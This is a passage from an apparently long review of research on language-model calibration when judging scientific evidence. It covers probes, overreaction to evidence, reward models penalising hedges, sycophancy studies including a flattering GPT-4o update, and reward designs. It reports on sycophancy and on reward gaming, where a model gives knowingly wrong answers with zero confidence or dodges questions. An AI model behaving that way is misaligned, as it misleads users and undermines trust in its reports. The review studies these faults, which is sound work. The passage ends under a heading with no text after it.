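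Most of the grades also did not come from experts. The Trialstreamer database, an automatically maintained collection of randomised trials, supplied 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims. Tayebi Arasteh ranked its trials by risk-of-bias score and labelled the top band "moderate", the middle "low" and the bottom "very low". A model given only a sentence about a trial's finding has no way to tell where the trial falls in that ranking. It might reasonably rate the evidence as strong, since GRADE starts evidence from randomised trials at "high". The study is therefore weaker evidence about disagreement with experts than its size suggests.

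The controls show what the probe was picking up.

| What predicted the grade | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.718 |
| Same probe, within one source of claims | 0.599 |
| Same probe, on clinical topics left out of its training | 0.580 |
| Same probe, on a grading system left out of its training | 0.520 |
| Word-based classifier, with no language model | 0.789 |

One control was a simple classifier that used only a claim's length, its density of hedges and how common its words are. It scored about 0.11 below the probe. The probe also still correlated with the grades after adjustment for these three features, so hedges and rare words don't explain the signal.

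As Tayebi Arasteh notes, the probes' signal comes largely from the wording of the claims. A classifier that used only the words and short strings of letters in each claim outperformed the probes, and adding activations from any of the 22 models did not improve it. After adjustment for the classifier's predictions, the probes' correlation with the grades fell to 0.11 and was not significant for any model. The smallest model gave the best result, so size did not help.

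The study concludes that models are poorly calibrated partly because they fail to express information they contain. This is true in a limited sense, because their activations encode a claim's vocabulary and a trained probe can use it. But the models do not seem to contain a general measure of evidence strength that they fail to report. When Tayebi Arasteh pushed six models' activations along the direction associated with the expert grade, their stated certainty changed no more than after a push in a random direction.

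A probe of this kind would probably also be unreliable on advocacy-toned text. It depends on vocabulary, which an advocate can change without doing another study. The probe might give a better grade to a weak finding rewritten in the language of a clinical guideline.

### Reacting to single findings

Another way to avoid uncertain reference grades is to use questions that experiments have already answered. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from real biological data in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* One kind of hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis, which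 the model does not see.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROC values of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 that results from always answering 0.5, because their probabilities were generally too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. This may be partly because half the benchmark's hypotheses are true by design, while the databases behind it are less balanced. Telling the models to start from 0.5 modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking.

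The same models overreacted to individual results. Igoe and colleagues measured the effect of the $k$th result by the change in log-odds,

$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \log\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}},$$

and compared it with how much the odds of the hypothesis being true actually changed. The ratio of justified change to stated change is a slope, $\beta$, which equals 1 for a well-calibrated reader. For the open-weight model Qwen3 answering without reasoning, it was 0.13. If such a model moved from 0.5 to 0.8, the result would on average have justified a move to only 0.54. The two frontier models were better but still overreacted. After training that rewarded good Brier scores, a version of Qwen3 reached 0.89, so the fault is at least partly correctable.

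Overreaction would make selective reporting more effective. In the earlier example with ten invented studies, six reported positives raised a trusting reader's confidence from 0.5 to 0.92. A reader with $\beta = 0.5$ would count each study twice and reach 0.99. On the full record of six positives and four negatives, the same reader would reach 0.84 instead of the correct 0.69. The study concerns evidence in a prompt, and nobody in it trained a model on one-sided findings.

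The models also weighted results differently from biologists. On the drug data, both frontier models gave too much weight to genome-wide summaries, which are only indirect evidence about a particular gene. People writing for the public often use such summaries instead of specific measurements.

### Other explanations for overconfidence

A model trained on a corpus full of advocacy would be expected to overrate weak claims. But several other causes would produce the same result, and the studies above don't separate these causes from advocacy.

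The training that turns a base model into an assistant can also make its confidence less accurate. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models on difficult exam questions. Calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53 for Gemma-3 12B, and from 0.06 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5 7B. The tuned Gemma's accuracy was 40%, so an error of 0.53 means its average confidence was about 93% if it was overconfident throughout. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found a smaller rise across six pairs of models, and another small rise from adding the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. Each base model and its tuned version were presumably pretrained on the same corpus, so the corpus alone can't account for the change.

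The content of the tuning examples may not matter much. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence after instruction tuning in several open models, although their developers had used different datasets. Scoring rules could add to this overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards a confident guess.

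However, these comparisons used questions with agreed answers. A base model can be well calibrated on exam questions because most text about them is right, and still be overconfident about microplastics because much of the text about them is slanted. Testing base and chat versions of a model on the same expert-graded claims would help identify the source of the overconfidence. Pretraining text would be a plausible cause if the base version already overrated weak claims, while later training would be the more likely cause if only the chat version did. ClimateX and its successors tested chat or instruction-tuned models, so their results can't distinguish between these causes.

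The prompt also affects the grades that models give. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, adding eight examples to the prompt changed which of the stronger grades the models tended to default to. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that every model it tested typically stated more than 80% confidence on medical exam questions, whether its answer was right or wrong. Those questions have settled answers, so slanted text about open questions is unlikely to have caused the overconfidence. Models may also tend to give high ratings in general. *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* found that three models consistently rated public health messages higher than experts did. Not all models are overconfident, however. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* found that Claude Sonnet was underconfident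 when predicting its own performance, while the other models tested were overconfident.

A researcher could separate a general tendency to give high numbers from a slant by asking about each claim and its denial. Suppose the evidence supports a probability $r$, slanted text has moved the model by $\delta$ towards the claim, and the question format adds $\phi$ to any answer. Then

$$p(\text{claim}) = r + \delta + \phi, \qquad p(\text{denial}) = 1 - r - \delta + \phi.$$

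The probabilities a model gives to a claim and its denial should add up to 1, and $\phi$ is half of any excess. If a model gives 0.8 to a claim and 0.4 to its denial, $\phi$ is 0.1. With $r = 0.5$, the remaining shift $\delta$ is 0.2. This method works for probabilities but not for grades, because the evidence for a claim and for its denial can both be weak. Separate answer options can help with grades. The test in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), for example, has options for "no difference", "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect", which a single confidence scale would not distinguish.

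A model that has memorised the IPCC's confidence label for a claim will match the experts on that claim even if slanted text has distorted its confidence in similar ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by using grades published after the model's training data ended. The later reports in ClimateX met this condition for GPT-3.5.

Comparing topics would test the advocacy explanation more directly. If it is right, models should be most overconfident on topics where one side has written most of the text, and should err in that side's direction. The Lacombe team's two datasets allow a crude comparison. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash overrated cancer hazards by 16% and climate statements by 6%. Alarming articles about carcinogens could explain the difference, but so could the datasets' different scales. For a better test, researchers could use a model with public training data, estimate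 the share of one-sided documents on each topic, and compare topics with similar expert grades and similar amounts of text.

A cleaner design would follow one model through its training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) did this for a different skill, choosing among options with given probabilities. For OLMo-2, the distance between the requested probabilities and the model's actual choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In another model family, instruction tuning made a base model worse at this skill, but further pretraining of the same base model on non-instruction text did not. Judging evidence is a different skill, but researchers could use the same design to study it. They would continue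 pretraining one copy of a base model on advocacy-toned text about contested science and another on neutral text about the same findings, then give both the same instruction and preference training. Testing both copies on expert-graded claims after every stage would show when any difference in confidence appeared and whether later training removed it.

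## Sycophancy and the effect of human preference training on certainty

A model that learned only from balanced text could still become overconfident during preference training if raters prefer confident answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. An experimenter could mistake either result for an effect of advocacy-toned text, and so needs a way to separate the effects of preference training from those of the text.

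### From a rater's choice to a model's answer

In the usual method, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. Training adjusts the scores so that

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The developer then trains the assistant to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the assistant used to give answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, the ideal result of this training is

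$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty.

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the assistant. Suppose two answers differ only in a hedge, and raters choose the unhedged one 55% of the time. The gap between their scores is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If the assistant used to hedge half its answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of an unhedged answer rise by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and the assistant then hedges only 12% of the time. The same arithmetic applies if raters slightly prefer answers that agree with their opinions.

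### Reward models that penalise doubt

The early evidence fits this account. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 from three stages of training. The base and instruction-tuned versions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the preference-trained version expressed certainty more often. The team also asked nine assistants from 2023 to mark how certain they were of their answers to exam questions. Of the answers the assistants marked as certain, 47% were wrong.

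The raters were only slightly biased against hedges. In four public preference datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt without especially liking emphasis. A reward model trained on these datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A model can sound sure just by dropping hedges. In an experiment with trivia questions, Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

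Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a public ranking, on questions with known answers. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics, the top-ranked model scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one in about 73% of comparisons.

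The penalty for hedging mostly didn't depend on whether doubt was appropriate. On mathematics questions, the top-ranked model always preferred the plain version of the right answer to the hedged one, whether or not it could identify that answer. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to stop hedging, but would not learn when a hedge is justified. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI was a partial exception on one set of factual questions. It preferred the hedged version 15% of the time when it could answer correctly and 76% of the time when it could not, so a reward model can learn to prefer hedging when it is justified.

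These questions all had agreed answers, and the hedge expressed personal doubt. A reward model might penalize a statement about the evidence, such as "the evidence is limited", less. If it doesn't, the bias would do more harm on contested questions, where the hedged answer is often the only correct one. Fein and colleagues also did not train assistants with these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the bias an assistant would learn.

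The reward models also favoured agreement with the user. On questions they otherwise got right, they scored a wrong answer higher 24% to 63% of the time when the user had suggested it. Removing a single direction from the reward models' activations greatly reduced the penalty for hedging, but the same technique could not reduce harmful agreement without side effects, such as reducing helpful agreement as well. Overconfidence and sycophancy may therefore be partly separate products of the same training.

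### A flattering update and its possible causes

Training on user approval may have distorted an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

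OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to catching flattery, because flattery raises the score. OpenAI published no measurements and called its explanation an early assessment. Its account also concerns agreement and flattery, which may or may not come with more certainty about science.

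Most sycophancy may begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models of three to eight billion parameters on three benchmarks after each stage of training. On one benchmark, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two opinions. The models sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time after pretraining and 80% to 92% after instruction tuning. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine pairs of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points. A later stage that rewarded automatically checkable answers had a larger effect in one case, raising OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 82% to 94%.

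This result weakens the common assumption that sycophancy must come from human raters, and it means that example answers deserve as much suspicion as preference data. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because the open models are small and learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or ratings from live users.

Experiments on warmth support that suspicion, because they produced sycophancy by training on example answers alone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, which contained 3,667 message pairs according to the 2025 preprint, and tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy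 theories and medicine.

Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for a drop in general knowledge in the smallest model. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The resulting changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning itself was probably not the cause. Instructing two models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

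In this study, tone changed what a model told users, which is consistent with the fall in pushback after Graham and colleagues' wellness-toned training. But warmth differs from advocacy, since a warm answer can be tentative. The study also measured errors on questions with known answers and did not measure stated confidence. Rewriting the training replies to make them warmer may also have removed some corrections, despite the aim of preserving content.

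### How sycophantic current models are

The best current models seldom abandon an answer they can prove. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested whether models would confirm correct solutions to engineering problems despite mistaken pushback. Gemini 4 Argon did so 98.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%, compared with 70.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, the commercial models together rejected the correct solution to 12.4% of the problems they had solved without pushback.

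There is no such proof for contested questions, and models are much easier to sway when they are undecided. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven frontier models whether the conduct in 240 short moral stories was wrong. They then asked again after adding a line from the user, and compared the results with a repeat run without that line. In the ten models of the main analysis, a fairly confident opposing opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on stories where a model's repeated answers had been divided than on stories where they had all agreed. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and was not swayed on either kind of story. The study tested moral rather than scientific questions, but if a model's answers about microplastics are similarly divided, a test built on settled facts will probably understate its sycophancy on that topic.

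How much a model yields also depends on the kind of pressure. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, however, an opposing opinion shifted Sonnet 5's verdicts by 25.5 points and Sonnet 4.6's by only 2.9. When the user mildly disputed the answer without stating an opposing view, Sonnet 5 shifted less than Sonnet 4.6, by 4.0 points compared with 15.2. Across models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a particular user.

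A model can also be sycophantic without changing its verdict, by choosing which considerations to mention. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the considerations that models offered for and against a user's initial leaning. Every model tested, including the leading chat models of September 2026, gave more for it than against it, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The result resembles advocacy-toned text written for one reader. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why even a user who follows Bayes' rule would be misled. The assistant picks examples by assuming the user's idea is right, and the user then treats them as independent evidence for it.

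### One question from three users

An experimenter can separate sycophancy from a learned slant by posing as three different users who ask the same open question, such as "Do microplastics in the arteries cause heart attacks?" A neutral user asks only that. A worried user first says they are sure the plastic in their body is harming them, and a sceptic first says the whole subject is media hype. Neither adds evidence, so the model has little reason to give them different probabilities.

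Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5. The invented results below show four possible patterns.

| Pattern | Neutral user | Worried user | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slant only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sycophancy only | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

A fixed shift for all three users indicates slant, and a shift that follows the user indicates sycophancy. If $r$ is the reference confidence, simple estimates of the two are

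$$\text{slant} = p_{\text{neutral}} - r, \qquad \text{sycophancy} = \frac{p_{\text{worried}} - p_{\text{sceptic}}}{2}.$$

In the last row, the slant is 0.20 and the sycophancy is 0.15. Testing with only the sceptical user would give 0.55, which looks almost calibrated because the two errors nearly cancel. With only the worried user, the result would be 0.85, and the slant would look much larger than it is.

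An experimenter can estimate sycophancy without a reference confidence, which makes the estimate useful for contested questions. Estimating slant requires either a reference confidence or a comparison model trained on neutral text about the same findings. A fixed shift can also come from a general tendency to give high numbers, so the experimenter should ask about the denial of the claim too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion, so the worried user and the sceptic should state their views in matching forms.

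Slanted training could also increase sycophancy. A worried user may write like the advocates in the training text, and author inference could then lead the model to give the advocate's answer. Suppose a comparison model expresses confidence of 0.50 to a neutral user, 0.55 to a worried user and 0.45 to a sceptic, while the model trained on slanted text gives 0.70, 0.90 and 0.50. The second model's slant is 0.20, and its sycophancy has risen from 0.05 to 0.20 because of the training text. Without the comparison model, an experimenter would attribute all of the sycophancy to preference training.

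### When moving towards the user is rational

A model can reasonably move towards a user's opinion when that opinion is evidence, such as a cardiologist's view about heart attacks. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) controls for this by asking models for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from an unspecified third person, and with the same opinion from the user. It measures sycophancy as the extra shift, in log-odds, when the opinion comes from the user rather than the third person.

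In the control, a third person held the opinion instead of the user. From a starting probability of 0.5, the average shifts would take GPT-4o mini to 0.58 in the control and 0.60 when the user held the opinion, so most of its movement was a response to an opinion from anyone. Llama 3.2 3B would move to 0.48 in the control and 0.63 when the user held the opinion, so nearly all of its movement depended on the opinion being the user's.

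Atwell and colleagues also measured how far a model's final probability for a claim is from the one its own estimates imply. Each model estimated the probability of the claim before seeing some evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should reach. If a model starts at 0.4 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, it should reach 0.57. If its final estimate is 0.60 with a neutral user and 0.75 with one who believes the claim, the user's opinion has raised its error from 0.03 to 0.18. Sycophancy sometimes reduced this error, when a model had adjusted too little for the evidence and the user's opinion moved its estimate in the right direction.

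This method needs no correct answer, so it suits open questions, though the team tested it on moral judgements, cultural norms and forecasts of how conversations end. It can't detect slant, because a model whose starting probability came from years of one-sided articles could update perfectly and still be badly overconfident. The three-user test with a neutral comparison model would reveal that overconfidence.

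Sycophancy may have little to do with pleasing anyone. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models factual questions, each with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Telling them that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models generally use whatever is in the prompt and so give too much weight to unsupported assertions. The private-grader test does not settle the question, because a habit that training rewarded with approval could persist when no approval is available.

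If they are right, reducing sycophancy also makes models less likely to accept correct suggestions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake, so some of Opus 5's apparent independence was a failure to accept valid corrections. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less likely to follow good sources.

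### Growing firmer with a sceptic

A model can also assert the scientific consensus more strongly when a user doubts it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether models retreat from settled science in response to such doubt. Three open models of seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution from users who were neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. No model retreated to false balance in these single answers. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of language asserting the consensus rose from 0.066 for neutral users to 0.185 for strong sceptics. Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose by 0.054, and Mistral 7B's hardly changed. Concerned users had almost no effect on any of the models.

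The threefold rise exaggerates the change in Llama's position. The measure counts phrases, and a reply to someone who denies the consensus will naturally mention the consensus more often. A separate judge found the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. A judge that graded each answer from 0 to 3 found almost no difference, because the answers were already near the top of the scale. Cheon also did not ask the models for probabilities, so they may have changed their wording without becoming more confident.

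The firmness was also uneven. With sceptical users, Llama used more consensus language when rebutting climate myths but slightly less when rebutting vaccine myths. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate, Llama's statements of fact weakened while its rebuttals of myths grew stronger, and the average hid both changes. Mistral's single answers may have stayed the same because it had not detected the user's scepticism, which a probe could barely find in its activations, rather than because it resisted the pressure.

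If a model becomes more confident when a user expresses doubt, whether that is good calibration depends on how confident it was to begin with. A bare expression of doubt contains very little evidence, so a well-calibrated model should state roughly the same probability to a sceptic as to anyone else. It can reasonably give the sceptic a longer explanation and correct a myth more directly. But if the probability it states also rises, either its answer to the neutral user was too low or its answer to the sceptic is too high.

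The mistake of becoming more confident when challenged does little harm on a settled question, and may even help. Suppose the evidence supports 0.98 and the model gives 0.93 to a neutral user but 0.98 to a sceptic. The firmer answer improves its expected Brier score by $(0.98-0.93)^2 = 0.0025$. On an open question where the evidence supports 0.5, a model that moves from that figure to 0.7 under challenge worsens its expected score by $0.2^2 = 0.04$, sixteen times as much. Its answer also gives a sceptic with justified doubts the impression that the question is nearly settled.

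A developer who tests only settled questions would approve of both models, because both would stand firm. On open questions, a good model should yield to evidence but not to insistence. It should not change its answer because a sceptic says that microplastics are overblown. If the sceptic explains that fat can mimic polyethylene, the model should become less sure of the amounts measured in the brain, unless it had already allowed for that. Nobody has repeated Cheon's experiment with contested claims. Qi and Lerman's results suggest that many models would give way on contested claims instead of growing firmer, since weak counter-evidence moved models much more on partly warranted health claims than on false ones.

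## Training a model to give balanced and calibrated answers

A developer who wants to counter the effect of advocacy-toned text should aim for an assistant whose confidence in each claim matches the evidence for it. Giving each side equal time would misrepresent the evidence, which is rarely split evenly, and hedging every sentence would understate the support for some claims that are well established even though the larger question is open.

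### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks whether there is plastic in their brain and whether it is harming them. An advocate might answer like this.

> Yes, and the trend is alarming. Scientists measured almost 50% more in 2024 than in 2016. You should clearly be cutting your exposure now.

A dismissive writer could answer with equally true findings.

> There is no need to worry. The method behind those headlines can mistake fat for plastic, and Germany's risk agency knows of no reliable evidence that microplastics in food harm health.

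An assistant that had learned to hedge everything might write this.

> Some studies suggest that there may be plastic in the human brain, although this is uncertain. The amount could be rising, and it might or might not affect health. Experts disagree, and more research is needed.

A calibrated answer would be closer to the following.

> Human brains very probably contain some plastic, since researchers using different techniques have found it there. The best-known study probably overstated the amount because its method can register fat as plastic, which also puts the reported rise since 2016 in doubt. Nobody knows whether the plastic does any harm. People with dementia had much higher readings, but the disease itself may let more plastic in.

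The last answer, the calibrated one, is the best of the four because its confidence differs from claim to claim. The hedged answer is equally tentative about whether plastic is present, which is fairly well supported, and whether it causes harm, about which little is known, so a reader can't tell which claim has better support. The calibrated answer also gives a reason for each doubt, so a reader who later hears of a measurement that fat can't distort will know which part of the answer to revise.

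Expected calibration error can fail to penalize the hedged answer, because a model that gives every claim the same probability can still get a perfect score of zero. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore reports this error but never uses it to choose between methods. The Brier score, where lower is better, does penalize the hedged answer. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.95 that plastic is present, answering 0.5 adds $0.45^2$, or about 0.20, to the expected score.

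### Editing the training text

The most direct remedy is to change the text the model learns from. A developer can add the findings an advocate left out, rewrite the tone, or attach a source and a date to each claim.

Adding omitted findings should help a model that combines evidence sensibly but makes no allowance for selection. In the earlier example of ten studies, the four missing negatives would bring such a reader from 0.92 back to 0.69. A model that matches frequencies may need much more text. Suppose a thousand slanted articles assert harm 90% of the time, and the developer wants the overall rate to be 50%. If neutral articles assert harm 30% of the time, the number $n$ that the developer must add satisfies

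$$\frac{900 + 0.3n}{1000 + n} = 0.5,$$

which gives $n = 2000$. Inserting the missing findings into the slanted articles themselves would take less text. The right amount also depends on the model, since mixing in ordinary answers nearly removed the rightward shift in Graham and colleagues' experiments but only halved the leftward one.

Rewriting advocacy text in a milder tone restores hedges but doesn't change the selection of evidence. At scale, a language model would have to do the rewriting, and Belem and colleagues showed that models often change the certainty of the findings they paraphrase. A milder tone can also hide a slant from the developer without weakening it, as happened with the one-sided economics answers written in a friendlier style.

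Dates matter because expert judgements change. For example, an undated article from before 2023 would teach a model a limit for bisphenol A that the European Food Safety Authority has since abandoned. The case for naming sources is weaker, since citing respected institutions made no difference to the claims that Slocum and colleagues planted.

All of these edits require an editor who knows what is missing. For the brain study, the editor would have to find the formal critique, the reply and the infrared study, then decide how much weight each deserves. The editor's own slant could affect that weighting. Even text written to be balanced can shift a model's answers, as the "balanced" economics set did.

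### Hedges that match the model's own consistency

Another approach changes only how sure a model's answers sound. A model asked the same question several times may give different answers without hedging any of them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this common fault with faithful uncertainty tuning, which builds training examples from the model's own output.

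1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. For each answer, a program calculates the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. A fixed scale turns that share into a phrase. Above 0.9 it is "certain", from 0.8 to 0.9 "very likely", from 0.4 to 0.55 "possible", and at 0.1 or below "impossible".
4. A second model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the hedged answers.

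The team tested three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on trivia questions. They scored how closely the certainty of each model's wording matched the consistency of its answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The original models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores to 0.55–0.59, while tuning raised them to 0.71–0.79. For the largest model, the gains carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points compared with the original model under the same prompt.

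The method would make a model's hedges reflect a slanted belief as accurately as a sound one. Suppose that before training on advocates' articles, an assistant gives the answer that plastic in the arteries causes heart attacks five times out of ten, and afterwards nine times out of ten. Before the training, each of those five answers agrees with four of the other nine, a share of 0.44, so the hedge is "possible". Afterwards, each of the nine agrees with eight of the other nine, a share of 0.89, so the hedge becomes "very likely", even though the articles may have contained no new evidence. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent models from being "confidently wrong", and they leave the accuracy of a model's beliefs to other stages of training.

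Consistency can also be a poor measure of the strength of evidence. More than half of the largest model's tuned answers to the main trivia set contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". Asked who directed a film, it might name someone and say it was almost impossible that this person had. The wording is faithful to the model's consistency, because the model rarely gave that name twice, but it sounds like a denial. If a model named a different biological mechanism each time someone asked how microplastics might harm the heart, it could call every one of them nearly impossible. The right answer is that nobody knows which mechanism operates, if any does.

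### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Reinforcement learning lets a model try many answers and strengthens whatever earns a high reward. When training models to reason, developers usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs the model nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

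$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the penalty doesn't discourage accuracy.

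The team trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions with source paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs so that the model often lacked information it needed. Training with the usual reward gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 when the reward included the Brier penalty. Prompting the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward.

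The model trained with the penalty was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar material. Across six other sets of questions, its average calibration error was 0.21, which was better than the conventionally trained model's 0.46 but seven times its own error on the questions it had trained on. Damani and colleagues also note that the penalty-trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

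A small change to the reward can teach a model to dodge questions. Without the first $y$ in the formula, which rewards correct answers, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a small model was trained on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every dataset. Doubling the Brier penalty also encourages the model to give up on hard questions, because the best expected reward becomes $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when the chance of a correct answer, $p$, is below 0.5. On questions with missing source paragraphs, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. An assistant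 with this habit would seem modest about microplastics but give the user no information about them.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from the assumption that people differ in how sure a model must be before they want an answer. Averaging the reward over confidence thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives the formula above. A regulator and a worried patient may need different levels of certainty before they act on a claim about microplastics, and a single accurate probability can serve both. Other work varies the training method. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes with a Brier-type loss, and *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to its confidence in the answer.

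These rewards depend on knowing whether an answer was right. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume a well-defined set of correct answers, which nobody has for the question of whether microplastics cause heart attacks. A developer could instead get a probability $r$ from experts and give the model a reward of $-(q-r)^2$, where $q$ is the model's own probability. The model can't exploit this reward by choosing a wrong answer, because the question fixes the claim and the model supplies only $q$. But it would also learn the experts' mistakes. Using another language model as the judge would be worse if that model had learned from the same slanted articles.

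Forecasting offers a partial solution, because questions about future events eventually get answers. Sarfati and colleagues work with such questions. A developer could ask whether a laboratory using a method other than pyrolysis will report a similar rise in brain plastic by a certain date. But forecasting what a laboratory will publish isn't quite the same as judging what is in the brain.

The remaining option is to train on settled questions and hope the calibration carries over to contested ones. The error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions suggests that it would carry over only in part, and topics with slanted training text may be harder still. When a model doesn't know a piece of trivia, its answers tend to vary, and it can learn to treat that variation as a reason for doubt. Advocacy-toned text might make its answers about microplastics consistent, which would remove that reason for doubt.

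### Retrieving a suitable hedge

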